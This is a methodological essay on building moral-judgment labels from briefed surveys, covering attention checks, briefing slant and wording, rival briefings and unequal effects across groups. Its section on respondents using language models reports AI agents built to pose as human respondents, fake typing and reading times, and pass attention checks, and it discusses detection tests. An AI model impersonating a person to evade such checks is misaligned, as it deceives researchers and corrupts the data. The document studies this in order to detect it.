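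Dropping everyone who fails the check can give the wrong estimate of the briefing's effect on readers, because readers may have held different views from non-readers to begin with. In the same invented survey, suppose that without a briefing 45% of readers and 32.5% of non-readers would have approved of the act, which makes the unbriefed figure for the whole population 40%. The briefing raises approval among readers to 55%. A researcher who drops the non-readers and compares 55% with the unbriefed 40% will report a shift of 15 points, although readers moved by only 10.

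*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* explains that dropping inattentive people from an experiment can bias the result if some characteristic affects both their attention and their answer, or if the answer itself affects their attention. Both are likely with moral questions. Religious belief, for example, might affect both whether someone reads a briefing on euthanasia and what they think of euthanasia, and a person who is already certain of their answer may stop reading.

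Dropping people also changes who is in the sample. In the German experiment, women made up 48.2% of the full sample but 51.6% of those who clicked on the logo, and the share with low education fell from 15.5% to 13.2%. These differences are small, but they matter if the briefing affects some groups more than others. Researchers can reweight the sample by sex and education, but not by characteristics they didn't measure.

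Keeping everyone also has a drawback, since Li and colleagues (2022) found that ignoring inattention gives a biased picture of political attitudes. In the experiments Lundmark examined, however, removing people who failed the checks did not change the conclusions. Those people still responded to the treatments on average, so people who fail a check can evidently still take in some of the material.

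A safer approach is to measure attention before anyone sees the briefing. All respondents read the same short practice text on an unrelated subject and answer factual questions about it before the software randomly assigns them to a briefing or no briefing. Researchers can then compare the attentive respondents in the two groups. The result still applies only to attentive people, so researchers should report it next to the figure for the full sample.

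### Getting more people to read

Shortening the text is the approach with the best evidence, since one paragraph kept the attention of 65% of the German respondents and four paragraphs kept the attention of 41%. But one paragraph on a hard moral case may leave out arguments that matter to people. Even the Dutch carbon-capture survey, which gave each technology a full page, ran this risk.

Rating tasks break a longer text into pieces, and the 1983 survey gave some evidence that they help people use the information in it. The ratings also leave a record that can help identify respondents who didn't read the reasons, since someone who gives every reason the same number probably hasn't read them.

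Another option is to slow people down. Ochoa, Turbina and Saris designed an experiment for an online panel in Mexico in which survey pages set a minimum time before people could continue, showed the question and the answer scale one after the other, or faded in the text letter by letter. A minimum time removes the main reward for skipping the text. The Germans who missed the request spent about as long on a page with four paragraphs as on a page with none, which suggests that they were saving time. But a timer can't make anyone read, and it annoys people who read quickly. A video can also play without anyone watching it.

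Researchers could also pay respondents for correct answers to questions about the briefing. This gives respondents a reason to read it, but mainly to find facts they might be asked about rather than to weigh them. It also gives them a reason to look for help with the answers.

### Respondents who use language models

Respondents can ask a chatbot to summarise the briefing or suggest an answer, or they can have an AI agent complete the whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent. It had an invented personal background and remembered its earlier answers. It spent a plausible reading time on each page, typed letter by letter and made spelling mistakes. It failed only 10 of 6,000 standard attention checks, and it correctly answered a factual question about a text on a disease outbreak. Time limits,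 trick instructions and factual checks therefore don't keep out a well-designed agent.

How often this happens in real surveys is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve providers, but 16% of those from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

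Other researchers have since made their own estimates. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran twelve tests for AI on seven platforms. They also ran the tests on 211 people in person to see how often the tests wrongly flag humans. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for copying and pasting in a survey about drones and privacy, and asked people whether they had used AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared 928 people's keystrokes with the text they submitted. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had the most direct evidence. They matched chat histories donated by 408 regular ChatGPT users to 712,930 survey submissions.

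| Study | Evidence of AI use | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Chat histories | 1% of submissions | not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | Copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% of people | 84% of people |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Keystrokes | about 9% of people | not studied |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of the five best tests | 6% of people | 41% of people |

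The choice of platform matters. MTurk is unsuitable for this work, and it stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. On Prolific, some of the 6% may not have used AI, since 2.4% of the people tested in person also failed. The 1% figure covers all sorts of studies, many of which required little writing, and excludes use of other chatbots, which most of the donors also used.

A paid reflection task is likely to attract more AI use than the average survey because it involves a lot of reading and often some writing. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts text-rich tasks in the highest-risk group. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help in submissions that took longer and in those that paid more, but Xu and Malkin found no increase when they doubled the length of their survey to ten minutes. Few people rely on AI regularly. In the chat-history study, 5% of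 the workers accounted for 64% of the submissions with AI help. This helps a survey that questions each person once, but in a labelling project where one worker judges hundreds of scenarios, a single heavy user could affect hundreds of labels.

Suppose half of people approve of an act and a popular chatbot always condemns it. If 1% of respondents submit the chatbot's verdict as their own, measured approval falls from 50% to 49.5%, which hardly matters. At 8% it falls to 46%, and at 41% to 29.5%. When researchers use these responses as labels to test AI systems, a model that agrees with the chatbot will also seem to agree with people.

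Zhang and colleagues observed such a shift on a real moral question, whether it is ethical to use AI to complete online surveys. People tested in person gave an average rating of 0.86, against 2.33 on MTurk. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was not clearly different from the in-person average. This is an extreme case, since people who use AI in surveys presumably find it more acceptable than others do.

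### How well detection works

Software that looks for machine-written text catches careless use of AI but little else. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that it did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Behavioural tests work better. The five best tests used by Zhang and colleagues included checks for unnatural typing and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Together they caught every agent that ran without human help, except one whose designer knew the tests in advance. That agent always escaped, but it cost $6.23 per survey, more than the $1 the survey paid.

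These tests are better at detecting agents than at detecting people who consult a chatbot and then answer for themselves. Detection is harder still on moral benchmarks, because most items need only a click and leave no typing to analyse. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, but Prolific's own detector covers only open-ended answers. Asking respondents for a written reason would provide some keystrokes, but they could ask a chatbot for the reason too.

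Comprehension questions still catch some respondents who use AI. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users answered one correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else, even though the leading chatbots could answer it. Many of the suspected users seem to have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. But at least 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, so the gap may have more to do with the platform than with AI.

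Almost nobody has measured how many people read a briefing through a chatbot's summary. Xu and Malkin deliberately left out the use of AI to understand questions. A summary might help someone who would otherwise have read nothing, but it would also replace a briefing that experts had checked for balance with unchecked text that differs between respondents.

Measures to prevent AI use are easy to apply but unreliable. Xu and Malkin detected AI use by none of the 50 people on Prolific they had asked not to use it and by 4 of the 50 they had not asked, a difference that could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of the responses were then irrelevant or answered open questions with just "yes" or "no". People who break the rules also lose no pay at present. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions with AI help where the instructions had clearly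 forbidden it and the researchers had made a payment decision, and all 60 were paid.

Removing suspected AI users brings back the problem of a biased sample. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people on Prolific were more likely to report using AI to help them write if they were male, Black, Republican, college-educated or new to the platform. The surest safeguard is to watch people as they answer, for example over a video call, but Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that this takes far more staff time. A benchmark builder could supervise a small random part of the sample and compare its answers with the rest. A large gap would be reason to distrust the unsupervised labels, although some of it could come from people answering differently when watched.

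## How the author, balance and framing of a briefing change answers

Van der Salm, van Knippenberg and Daamen showed in their 1997 test of the choice questionnaire that respondents pay attention to a briefing and also take in whatever slant its author gave it. Vlek, a critic of the method, had called for further experiments to test its crucial assumptions, in *Keuze-enquête met informatiebeoordeling. Een weerwoord aan Neijens, De Ridder en Saris*.

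De Best-Waldhober and Daamen describe an experiment in which all respondents followed the same procedure and chose among the same six ways of supplying electricity, but read one of two versions of the text. Version A described coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide slightly more favourably than version B did, and natural gas plants slightly less favourably. People who read version A rated the consequences of coal better and chose coal more often, while those who read version B did the same for gas. The differences in choices were statistically significant.

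Both groups did the same demanding and unfamiliar task, so effort and novelty cannot explain why their choices differed. Respondents were using the text, so its author could influence the result, though the experiment does not show how far a determined author could move it. The changes were slight, but they pushed two options in opposite directions at once, which widens the gap between the versions. Few people had firm views on this policy question, and people may be harder to sway on a moral question they have thought about for years.

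An author's influence makes the recovery ratio harder to interpret. Suppose 40% of people approve of an act in a raw survey and 55% approve after full deliberation. Approval is 46% after one author's briefing and 54% after another's. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.93, so the same survey design looks mediocre or excellent depending on who wrote the briefing.

### Who writes and approves the text

The Dutch researchers relied mainly on committees to prevent slant. The 1983 steering committee, whose members came from opposing camps, made clear to readers that the options were disputed. The gas card that Neijens and colleagues reproduce began with the statement that some experts recommended this amount of gas and others considered it excessive. For the 1993–94 survey, experts compiled the information and an independent committee had to approve it. The experts agreed on most points but not on whether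 using nuclear energy would help nuclear weapons to spread. Van Knippenberg and Daamen report that respondents therefore read that most experts expected no such effect and some did. A bare statement that experts disagreed would not have shown respondents which view was more common.

How well a committee guards against a slanted briefing depends on who sits on it. The committee for the 2004 carbon-capture survey judged the text valid, impartial and even-handed. Of its eleven members, two worked for Shell, three for government ministries and three for the organisations that funded the project. Another had already helped to define the choice problem. The researchers had interviewed an expert from an environmental organisation while compiling the information, but no such organisation had a seat on the committee. The people most likely to object to carbon capture therefore took no part in the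 final check, though this doesn't prove that the text was slanted.

Researchers can also ask respondents whether the text was fair. In 2004, 62.6% of respondents rated the text towards the impartial end of the scale, while 18.8% considered it one-sided. These ratings help catch loaded language, but people seldom notice what an author has left out. For example, 62.8% of respondents said they did not feel limited in their choice, even though every option involved carbon capture.

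The committee's rules would need to change for moral items. According to Sociometric Research Foundation, members may disagree about consequences but must agree on which information is relevant. In a dispute like the one over the dying brother's diaries, that rule would exclude the reasons people disagree about. A better rule would let each side add a limited number of reasons, with no veto over the other side's.

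### What "balanced" can mean

The simplest standard is equal space, with as many lines or arguments for an option as against it. This is easy to check but can misrepresent a lopsided case. Only one of the six statements on the 1983 gas card, the one about income for the treasury, described a clear advantage. To reach three for and three against, the committee would have had to cut real drawbacks or pad the list of benefits.

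Another standard is equal strength. An author could ask a test group to rate each argument, then edit the text until both sides seem equally convincing. This is fairer than setting an eloquent case against a clumsy one, but one side may have better arguments. Suppose well-informed people would reject an act by 80% to 20%. If the author weakens the case against it to match the case for it, the editing may distort the label by making respondents split almost evenly.

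When a dispute is about facts, a briefing can avoid both problems by staying faithful to the evidence. The statement on nuclear weapons met this standard because it reported a minority view as a minority view. *Participatory Methods Toolkit*, a guide that covers deliberative polls, sets a similar standard by defining balanced information as information that captures the views of experts from all sides. But there is no comparable evidence about how much a promise should weigh against a person's safety. For moral items, a reasonable standard is to report facts as the evidence supports them and let informed supporters of each position approve the statement of their own case. This standard rightly does not guarantee that the positions will get equal space or be equally persuasive.

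### Which facts to include

A briefing can push readers one way even if every sentence in it is accurate. The coal card of 1993–94 contained two comparisons about acid rain. Extra coal plants would contribute about twice as much as gas plants of the same output, and they would raise the electricity supply's total contribution by about 8%. A reader who saw only the first comparison would probably think worse of coal than one who saw only the second. Giving both, as the card did, is a good rule for moral briefings that mention risks.

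In a 2004 survey of 1,205 Americans, summarised by de Best-Waldhober and Daamen, Curry and colleagues tested whether a few facts would change people's answers. Respondents chose which of seven ways to generate electricity they thought best while addressing global warming. About half received information on the fuels then in use and on how some options would affect prices and emissions. Support for renewable energy was 49% without the information and 25% with it, while support for carbon capture was 6% without it and 16% with it. The survey cannot show which fact made the difference, although Curry and colleagues suggest it was price. An author who cared more about landscape or safety could have written an equally accurate text and obtained a different result.

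A single fact may matter less in a long briefing. In the Dutch carbon-capture survey, respondents' ratings of any one consequence of gas fuel cells correlated only weakly (0.13 to 0.38) with their overall grade. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen infer that changing one consequence would hardly shift opinion. In moral cases, however, one fact, such as whether a patient consented, may decide the matter for nearly everyone.

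### Wording, answer options and order

Moral words often imply a judgment. *The power of moral words* (2019) used a game in which one player decides whether to keep a sum of money or let another player have it. The researchers described the same choice with six verbs, including "steal", "take", "give" and "donate", and found that loaded words changed what people did. A separate group of 221 Americans only judged how right or wrong it was to steal, not to steal, to donate, not to donate and so on.

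Wording is a serious problem for a briefing because a neutral word may not exist. "A doctor helps a patient to die" and "a doctor kills a patient who has asked to die" can describe the same injection. People who accept euthanasia will object to the second wording, and people who reject it may consider the first a euphemism. Stating plainly who does what, with what intention and with whose consent, avoids some of these objections. Where both sides still reject each other's wording, researchers can give each version to half of the sample and measure how much the wording changes answers.

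The answer options also affect the result. Clearer Thinking asked a predominantly conservative group of Americans the same policy question, whether their country spends too much or too little on defence, with different sets of options. The share answering "too little" was 61% with one set and 30% with another. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) applies a similar design to moral dilemmas. In one experiment people chose between the two original options, and in another they could also choose a compromise or an alternative that reframed the problem. Only 31 people took part across both experiments, so the labels for any one dilemma are uncertain, but benchmark builders could use the design on a larger scale.

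Order affected grades in the carbon-capture survey, which presented six technologies in three different sequences. A small-scale method of making hydrogen for vehicles received an average grade of 6.9 when it came first, 6.4 when it came fourth and 6.2 when it came last. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen call the effect small by the usual statistical convention. But the 0.75-point difference between presenting the method first and last was larger than the 0.57 points separating the best-graded technology from the worst. Two of the six technologies showed no clear order effect, but using only one sequence could still have changed the ranking. The researchers averaged the grades across the three sequences, and a moral survey can also average out order effects by shuffling both the scenarios and the arguments.

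Hearing one side at a time can also produce support that does not last. In a British study from 2004, panels of eight and nine citizens questioned experts on carbon capture over several meetings. One panel became more favourable after learning how the technology could help against global warming, then less favourable after a critical presentation by an independent academic. A poll taken between the two presentations would have recorded the favourable view. Such small panels provide only weak evidence, but the result is a good reason to show respondents both sides before they answer any questions.

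A named source could also bias respondents, since people may judge a text on abortion differently if they learn that a church or a clinic wrote it. The closest Dutch evidence is indirect. In 2003, Huijts surveyed 112 people living above a gas field and found that those with more trust in government and industry felt differently about storing carbon dioxide, even though everyone had read an explanation first. A direct test would give everyone the same moral briefing and vary only the author's name. Until someone runs this test, the cautious course is to leave the name off and describe the review procedure instead.

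Telling people what others think carries a similar risk. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), each participant judged two of 135 real-life moral dilemmas and said how confident they were. Before judging them again, participants saw how controversial each dilemma was, how certain other people were, or both, while a control group did another task instead. Controversy and certainty together shaped the verdicts. The split among experts on nuclear weapons was useful evidence about a fact, but a moral briefing should present the arguments without saying how many people accept each one. Otherwise the label will partly reflect respondents' deference to the majority.

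### When the list contains only consequences

A briefing that lists only consequences may favour people who judge acts by their results. In the diaries case, for example, nearly every consequence was a reason to give the diaries to the museum. A briefing can favour the same people even when it gives each side an equal number of reasons. In another invented case, Maria's elderly neighbour has begun to fall at home. His mind is clear, and he has made her promise not to tell his children. Should she tell them? Here are two possible briefings.

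| | Consequences | Duties, rights and loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| For telling | His children could install rails and an alarm. Another fall might kill him. | His children trust her to be honest with them. If they ask how he is, she would have to deceive them. |
| Against telling | His children may press him to move into a care home. He may stop telling Maria when he falls. | She gave him her word. It is his life, and he is able to decide for himself. |

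Each briefing gives two reasons on each side, and all eight are plausible. A committee that checked only for equal space would approve both. But the briefing on consequences will probably increase support for telling the children, because nothing else in it is as serious as a death. The briefing on duties and rights never mentions that he might die, and it emphasizes the promise and his right to decide. Everyone already knows about the promise from the scenario, so the two briefings differ mainly in what they make people think about.

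A fair defence of listing only consequences is that a briefing is meant to tell respondents what they don't know. They already know that promises matter, but they may not know how dangerous falls are for old people. This defence is persuasive for technical questions, such as whether to require a new vaccine. It is weaker for a case like Maria's, where most of the relevant facts are familiar and the briefing mainly directs respondents' attention. If they also have to rate each consequence, they spend several minutes on one kind of reason and none on the others.

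Listing other reasons next to the consequences, as in the diaries case, would help here too. *The Moral Debater* (2022) shows how to vary the kind of reason while keeping the conclusion fixed. For each side of ten topics, its software produced one argument about care and fairness, one about loyalty, authority and purity, and one with no set moral theme. Three liberals and three conservatives read all sixty arguments. Six readers are far too few to show which arguments persuade whom, but a benchmark builder could use the same method to check that each side of a briefing appeals to more than one kind of moral concern.

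A mixed briefing is longer. Maria's case would need eight reasons instead of four, and Rettig and Blom found that far fewer people read a longer text to the end. The author would still have to decide how many reasons of each kind to include, and a text with six reasons about consequences and two about duties would keep much of the original imbalance.

### Rival briefings

No author can be neutral about every choice, so researchers can ask several authors to independently write briefings on the same item and randomly assign respondents to the versions. The difference in responses between versions measures how much answers depend on the author. Each version should contain reasons on both sides, because someone who has read only one side has not given a considered judgment.

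Suppose 300 people read each of the two briefings on Maria's case, and 60% of the first group and 44% of the second think she should tell the children. Pooling all 600 gives 52%, with a 95% interval from sampling error of about 48% to 56%. This narrow interval contains neither group's result. A more accurate label would give a range from 44% to 60%, with 52% as the midpoint. A benchmark could accept any answer from a model within that range, or leave the item out if the range is too wide to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

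More respondents would not narrow this range, because they would be reading the same two texts. If many authors write briefings independently, the uncertainty in the average is roughly

standard error = √(σ²/k + p(1 − p)/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of approval between briefings, k is the number of briefings, n is the total number of respondents and p is average approval. Take σ as 8 percentage points and p as about 50%. With four briefings and 600 respondents the standard error is 4.5 points, compared with 2.0 if the author made no difference. Doubling the respondents only reduces it to 4.3 points, but doubling the briefings reduces it to 3.5.

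The formula assumes that the authors are a fair sample of the people who might reasonably have written the text. Two briefings designed to pull readers in opposite directions, like those on Maria's case, are better treated as a stress test. If approval hardly differs between them, the label would probably hold whichever competent author wrote the briefing. If it differs greatly, the item needs more briefings or a label with a wide range. Writing several briefings for every item would be a lot of work, so a benchmark builder might do it for a random sample of items, estimate σ from those, and apply it to the rest.

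Rival briefings would also make comparisons with full deliberation more reliable. Deliberators receive a booklet too. If the survey uses the same booklet, its slant will push both groups the same way and make the survey look like a better substitute than it is. If the two groups receive different texts, a gap between their answers may come from the texts' authors rather than the lack of discussion. Researchers can separate these effects by writing at least two briefings and giving each to some deliberators and some survey respondents.

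## Which groups a briefing changes most

Even a fair briefing that everyone reads may change some people's answers more than others'. For example, it might mainly change graduates' answers, or push supporters of rival parties further apart, and you couldn't see either effect in the average shift. Nearly all the evidence on this concerns policy opinions and beliefs about political facts, so it is only a rough guide to how briefings change moral judgments.

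### Education and involvement in the 1993–94 survey

In the Dutch energy survey of 1993–94, van Knippenberg and Daamen expected the briefing to work best for people with the ability and motivation to think it through. They measured ability by education and motivation by questions about involvement in the energy issue. Respondents had rated the consequences of six options and then chosen one of ten permitted pairs. Van Knippenberg and Daamen ranked the ten pairs by each respondent's own ratings, from 1 for the best to 10 for the worst. A pair chosen at random would have an average rank of 5.5.

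| | Least educated | Middle group | Most educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the chosen pair | 3.02 | 2.74 | 2.16 |
| Chose their own top-rated pair | 46% | 48% | 55% |
| Options changed two months later, out of 2 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reported effect on their opinions, on a 7-point scale | 3.67 | 2.97 | 2.90 |

Better-educated people chose more in line with their own ratings, as did people who were more involved in the issue. On average, the pair chosen by the more involved stood at 2.32 in their own ranking, compared with 2.79 for the less involved. Even the least educated did far better than chance, but 20% of them chose a pair from the bottom half of their own ranking, while only 7% of the most educated did.

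Two months later, 202 of the respondents faced the same choice again, without any information about the consequences. The least educated changed an average of 1.13 of their two options. Picking a pair at random would have changed between 1.1 and 1.4 options, depending on the original choice, so their second choices bore little relation to their first. The figure is imprecise because the groups were small. Among the least educated, the more involved changed fewer options (0.91) than the less involved (1.21).

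Yet the least educated also reported the greatest effect on their opinions. Two invented respondents show how all three results can be true. Piet left school early and has never thought about power stations. Much of the briefing is new to him, so he feels that it has changed his views. He finds it hard to weigh so many unfamiliar facts, and his choice doesn't quite match his ratings. Two months later he has forgotten most of the facts and chooses differently. Els is an engineer who already knew most of what was on the cards. She reports little change, makes a choice that fits her ratings and repeats it two months later.

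Other explanations are possible. Van Knippenberg and Daamen point out that less educated people may be more willing to admit that a text influenced them, and that people may misjudge how much their opinions have changed. The effects people reported were almost unrelated to how well their choices matched their ratings (a correlation of −0.03) and only weakly related to how much they changed their choices later (0.12). Better-educated people may also have steadier opinions on energy, with or without a briefing.

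We can't tell from the survey which group the briefing changed most, because nobody answered the question before reading it. When Piet switched two months later, he may have returned to the answer he would have given before the briefing or picked a new one. To find out, researchers would need to split each education group at random, give one part the question alone and the other part the question with the briefing, then ask both again later. Until someone does this for moral questions, labels from less educated respondents deserve particular caution, since their answers after a briefing may not last.

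Some people also drop out before they give a briefed answer. Age and education explained 5% of the variation in completion in the 1983 survey. That figure could reflect a large gap, since a completion rate of 90% in one half of a sample and 72% in the other would produce it. Neijens and colleagues also found that cognitive ability and involvement explained at most 7% of the variation in whether people's choices were consistent with their ratings. Consistency of 80% in one half and 56% in the other would produce roughly that figure.

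In a Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel of randomly selected citizens studies a ballot proposal and writes a summary for other voters. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (2025) analyses American survey experiments on 13 such panels, with more than 10,000 respondents. The panels' work increased knowledge of the policies about equally across many groups, though racial and ethnic minorities and people in some income brackets gained slightly less. Differences in prior knowledge did not explain the smaller gains. Equal gains in knowledge may still change opinions unequally, because the same fact may matter more to one group than to another.

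### Estimating informed opinion without a briefing

Political scientists can also use statistics to estimate what people would think if they knew more. They ask each respondent for an opinion, some background details and answers to a knowledge quiz. They then compare the opinions of people with similar backgrounds but different quiz scores, and predict what everyone would say with a high score. The method is attractive because it needs no briefing.

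Bartels's *How smart is the American voter?* describes how he used this approach in 1996 to compare people's actual votes in presidential elections with the votes they would have cast if "fully informed". His results contradicted the ideas that shortcuts let uninformed people vote as if they were informed and that their errors cancel out in the total. *Who speaks for the people?* (Althaus, 1996) applied the approach to policy opinions and found that surveys make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would be if everyone were equally well informed.

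In its simplest form, the model is

P = a + bX + cK + dXK,

where P is the probability that someone approves, X is a background characteristic such as age, and K is the quiz score, from 0 for low to 1 for high. The last term allows knowledge to have a different effect in different groups. To estimate informed opinion, researchers set K to 1 for everyone and average the predictions. Real models include many characteristics and usually replace the straight line with a curve that keeps P between 0 and 1.

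Suppose a survey asks whether it is acceptable to pay people for donating a kidney. Half the respondents are under 50, and the quiz covers the risks to donors and the shortage of kidneys. These are the invented results:

| Age | Scored high on the quiz | Approve, low scorers | Approve, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 50 and over | 60% | 40% | 50% |

If X is 0 for younger people and 1 for older people, the formula becomes P = 0.30 + 0.10X + 0.30K − 0.20XK. In the raw survey, 36% of younger people and 46% of older people approve, or 41% overall. With K set to 1 for everyone, approval is higher among younger people, at 60% compared with 50% among older people, or 55% overall. Counting only the high scorers would give 52.5%, because three quarters of them are older, while the full sample is split equally between the two age groups.

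A raw survey can underrepresent the considered views of people who know less. According to *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, poorly informed people choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they do answer. Random answers do not cancel out if one group gives more of them. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group really favour a policy. If half of the second group answers at random, 35% of that group will appear to favour it, and the total will be 57.5% instead of 50%. Althaus found that well-informed Americans tended to be richer, older, white and male, so raw surveys can give extra weight to their views.

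The main objection to simulated informed opinion is that informed people may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. A curious person might both read about kidney donation and be more open to unusual policies, but reading the same facts would not make everyone else as open. In the example, if half the difference between high and low scorers of the same age comes from such traits, informing everyone would raise approval only from 41% to 48%. The problem is also serious in real data, where techniques that reduce the bias often shrink the estimated effect of political information to between a half and a quarter of its original size.

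Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the statistical method with deliberative polling on the same sample of people. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion on a range of policy issues. This supports the general idea that raw answers differ from informed ones, but to supply labels, the statistical method would also need to predict the direction and size of the change on each item.

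For moral items, it may also be unclear what the quiz should test. Knowledge of surgical risks is relevant to whether kidney donors should be paid, but no quiz can identify who best understands whether a promise to a dead brother is binding. A general knowledge quiz would mostly show how educated people judge the case. Even when the relevant facts are clear, a randomly assigned briefing gives better evidence than the statistical method of how those facts change people's answers. The statistical method is more useful for identifying groups whose raw answers may need a closer look.

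### Political loyalties and responses to facts

People often hold false beliefs that suit their party. The American Prospect's *Irrational Voter* gives two examples from Bartels. In 1988, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, a Republican, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said the budget deficit had increased under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, although it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. These surveys show that party loyalty can distort what people believe, but nobody gave the respondents the correct figures and measured whether they changed their minds.

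Knowledge does not always bring opponents closer either. In *Preempting polarization*, Kashner and Stalinski cite a finding by Kahan and colleagues that cultural groups disagreed more about climate change when their members knew more science. They also cite evidence that non-partisan information often has little effect, especially on people with well-defined views. The science literacy finding has the same weakness as simulated informed opinion, since people who know more science may differ in other ways.

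Some psychologists have argued that contrary evidence makes people hold their original view more strongly, an effect researchers call backlash. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper reported such an effect in an experiment on capital punishment, a policy question with a moral side. Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that claims of backlash rest on weak research designs. He reports a redesigned version of the capital punishment experiment, with 682 people, and many other persuasion experiments, none of which produced backlash. In general, people who disagreed at the start moved in the same direction by similar amounts, typically about five percentage points.

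One of Coppock's experiments tested a newspaper article by a Republican senator in favour of a flat income tax. Some people read the article, a control group did not, and everyone rated the policy from 1 to 7. In an online sample, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among journalists, lawyers and other people connected to policymaking, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats, though the effect on Democrats was not clearly different from zero.

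These results count against backlash, but in the online sample Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, which widened a gap of just over one point by another 0.59. Ten days later, Republicans retained 80% of the effect and Democrats 58%, so the extra gap was still about 0.6. This widening matters for a benchmark that reports differences between groups.

Several political scientists raised related doubts in Coppock's *Conversation Among Critics* (2023). John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as much as the other. Diana Mutz pointed out that groups moving in parallel never reach agreement. Andrew Little suggested that biased reasoning might explain why they don't converge, and that information is more likely to produce agreement about facts than about policy. His last point probably applies even more to moral questions, where people can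 accept every fact and still disagree about which matters most.

*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) helps to explain why some researchers find resistance and others do not. Its experiments tested information about the effect of Barack Obama's healthcare law on medical costs. In the first, 1,514 people read either an unrelated text or an argument for or against the law, based on strong or weak evidence. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the argument they read, even when it conflicted with their party's position. On average, the gap between their attitudes to the law narrowed by about four percentage points. Stronger evidence produced larger changes but did not make either side more biased. Most of the effects had faded after 80 days, and there was no sign that people held on to information that suited their side for longer.

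In the second experiment, with 4,506 people, Kim either stirred up some respondents' hostility toward the opposing party before they read the information or put insulting remarks in the text. These respondents became less receptive to information that challenged their side and more receptive to information that supported it. After reading the same information, these Democrats and Republicans disagreed with each other more than those who had read none.

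A moral survey should keep insults out of its briefing and avoid reminding people of political conflict just before they read it. Questions about party loyalty could go at the end or in a separate earlier survey. Insults are a particular concern in briefings that use advocates' own words, because the most authentic version of an argument may also be the most hostile.

Some evidence suggests that information can sometimes move partisans much more than Coppock's typical effect of about 0.1 standard deviations. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports an experiment with 871 Republicans just before the 2024 presidential election. Accurate information raised their confidence in American elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations compared with general political information. The effect was similarly large among highly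 engaged Republicans and was still present two weeks later, after the election. These were beliefs about facts that evidence could directly address, so a moral briefing may have a much smaller effect.

Statements about which party supports a policy work differently from arguments, and Coppock excludes them from his claim. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republicans more favourable to it and Democrats less so. *Partisans receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* tested 48 arguments on 24 policy issues. Some people also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the argument. The leader's position often influenced them more than the argument did, but it did not reduce the argument's effect. In two other large experiments, described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*,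 factual details about a policy weakened the influence of party positions.

A briefing can still inform people who know where their party stands, but adding party positions may increase disagreement between the parties' supporters. A moral briefing should usually omit the positions of parties, churches and other groups that respondents identify with. Even a single term can suggest a party's position to respondents. Kashner and Stalinski cite an experiment in which the share of Republicans who accepted that the problem was real was 16 percentage points lower when the question called it "global warming" instead of "climate change".

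### What unequal effects do to a label

Very different changes within groups can produce the same overall label. Suppose a sample consists of two equally large groups, and a briefing raises overall approval of an act from 40% to 50%. That could happen in several ways:

| | Group A | Group B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw survey | 30% | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| Both groups move equally | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20 points |
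| Only group A moves | 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| Only group B moves | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40 points |

If full deliberation would raise approval to 55%, the recovery ratio is 0.67 for all three briefed results. The label is also 50% each time, but the groups agree in one case and are deeply divided in another. A model that predicts 50% approval for everyone would match the total in every case, but it would badly misjudge both groups if only group B had moved.

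A narrower gap between groups is not necessarily a better result. If two groups disagree because one has a fact wrong, a good briefing should bring them closer together. But if they disagree about the value of loyalty or personal freedom, it might leave the gap unchanged, or even widen it by making the stakes clearer. A slanted briefing could also close the gap by pushing both groups toward the same answer. The best check is to compare the gap after the briefing with the gap between members of the same groups who have deliberated.

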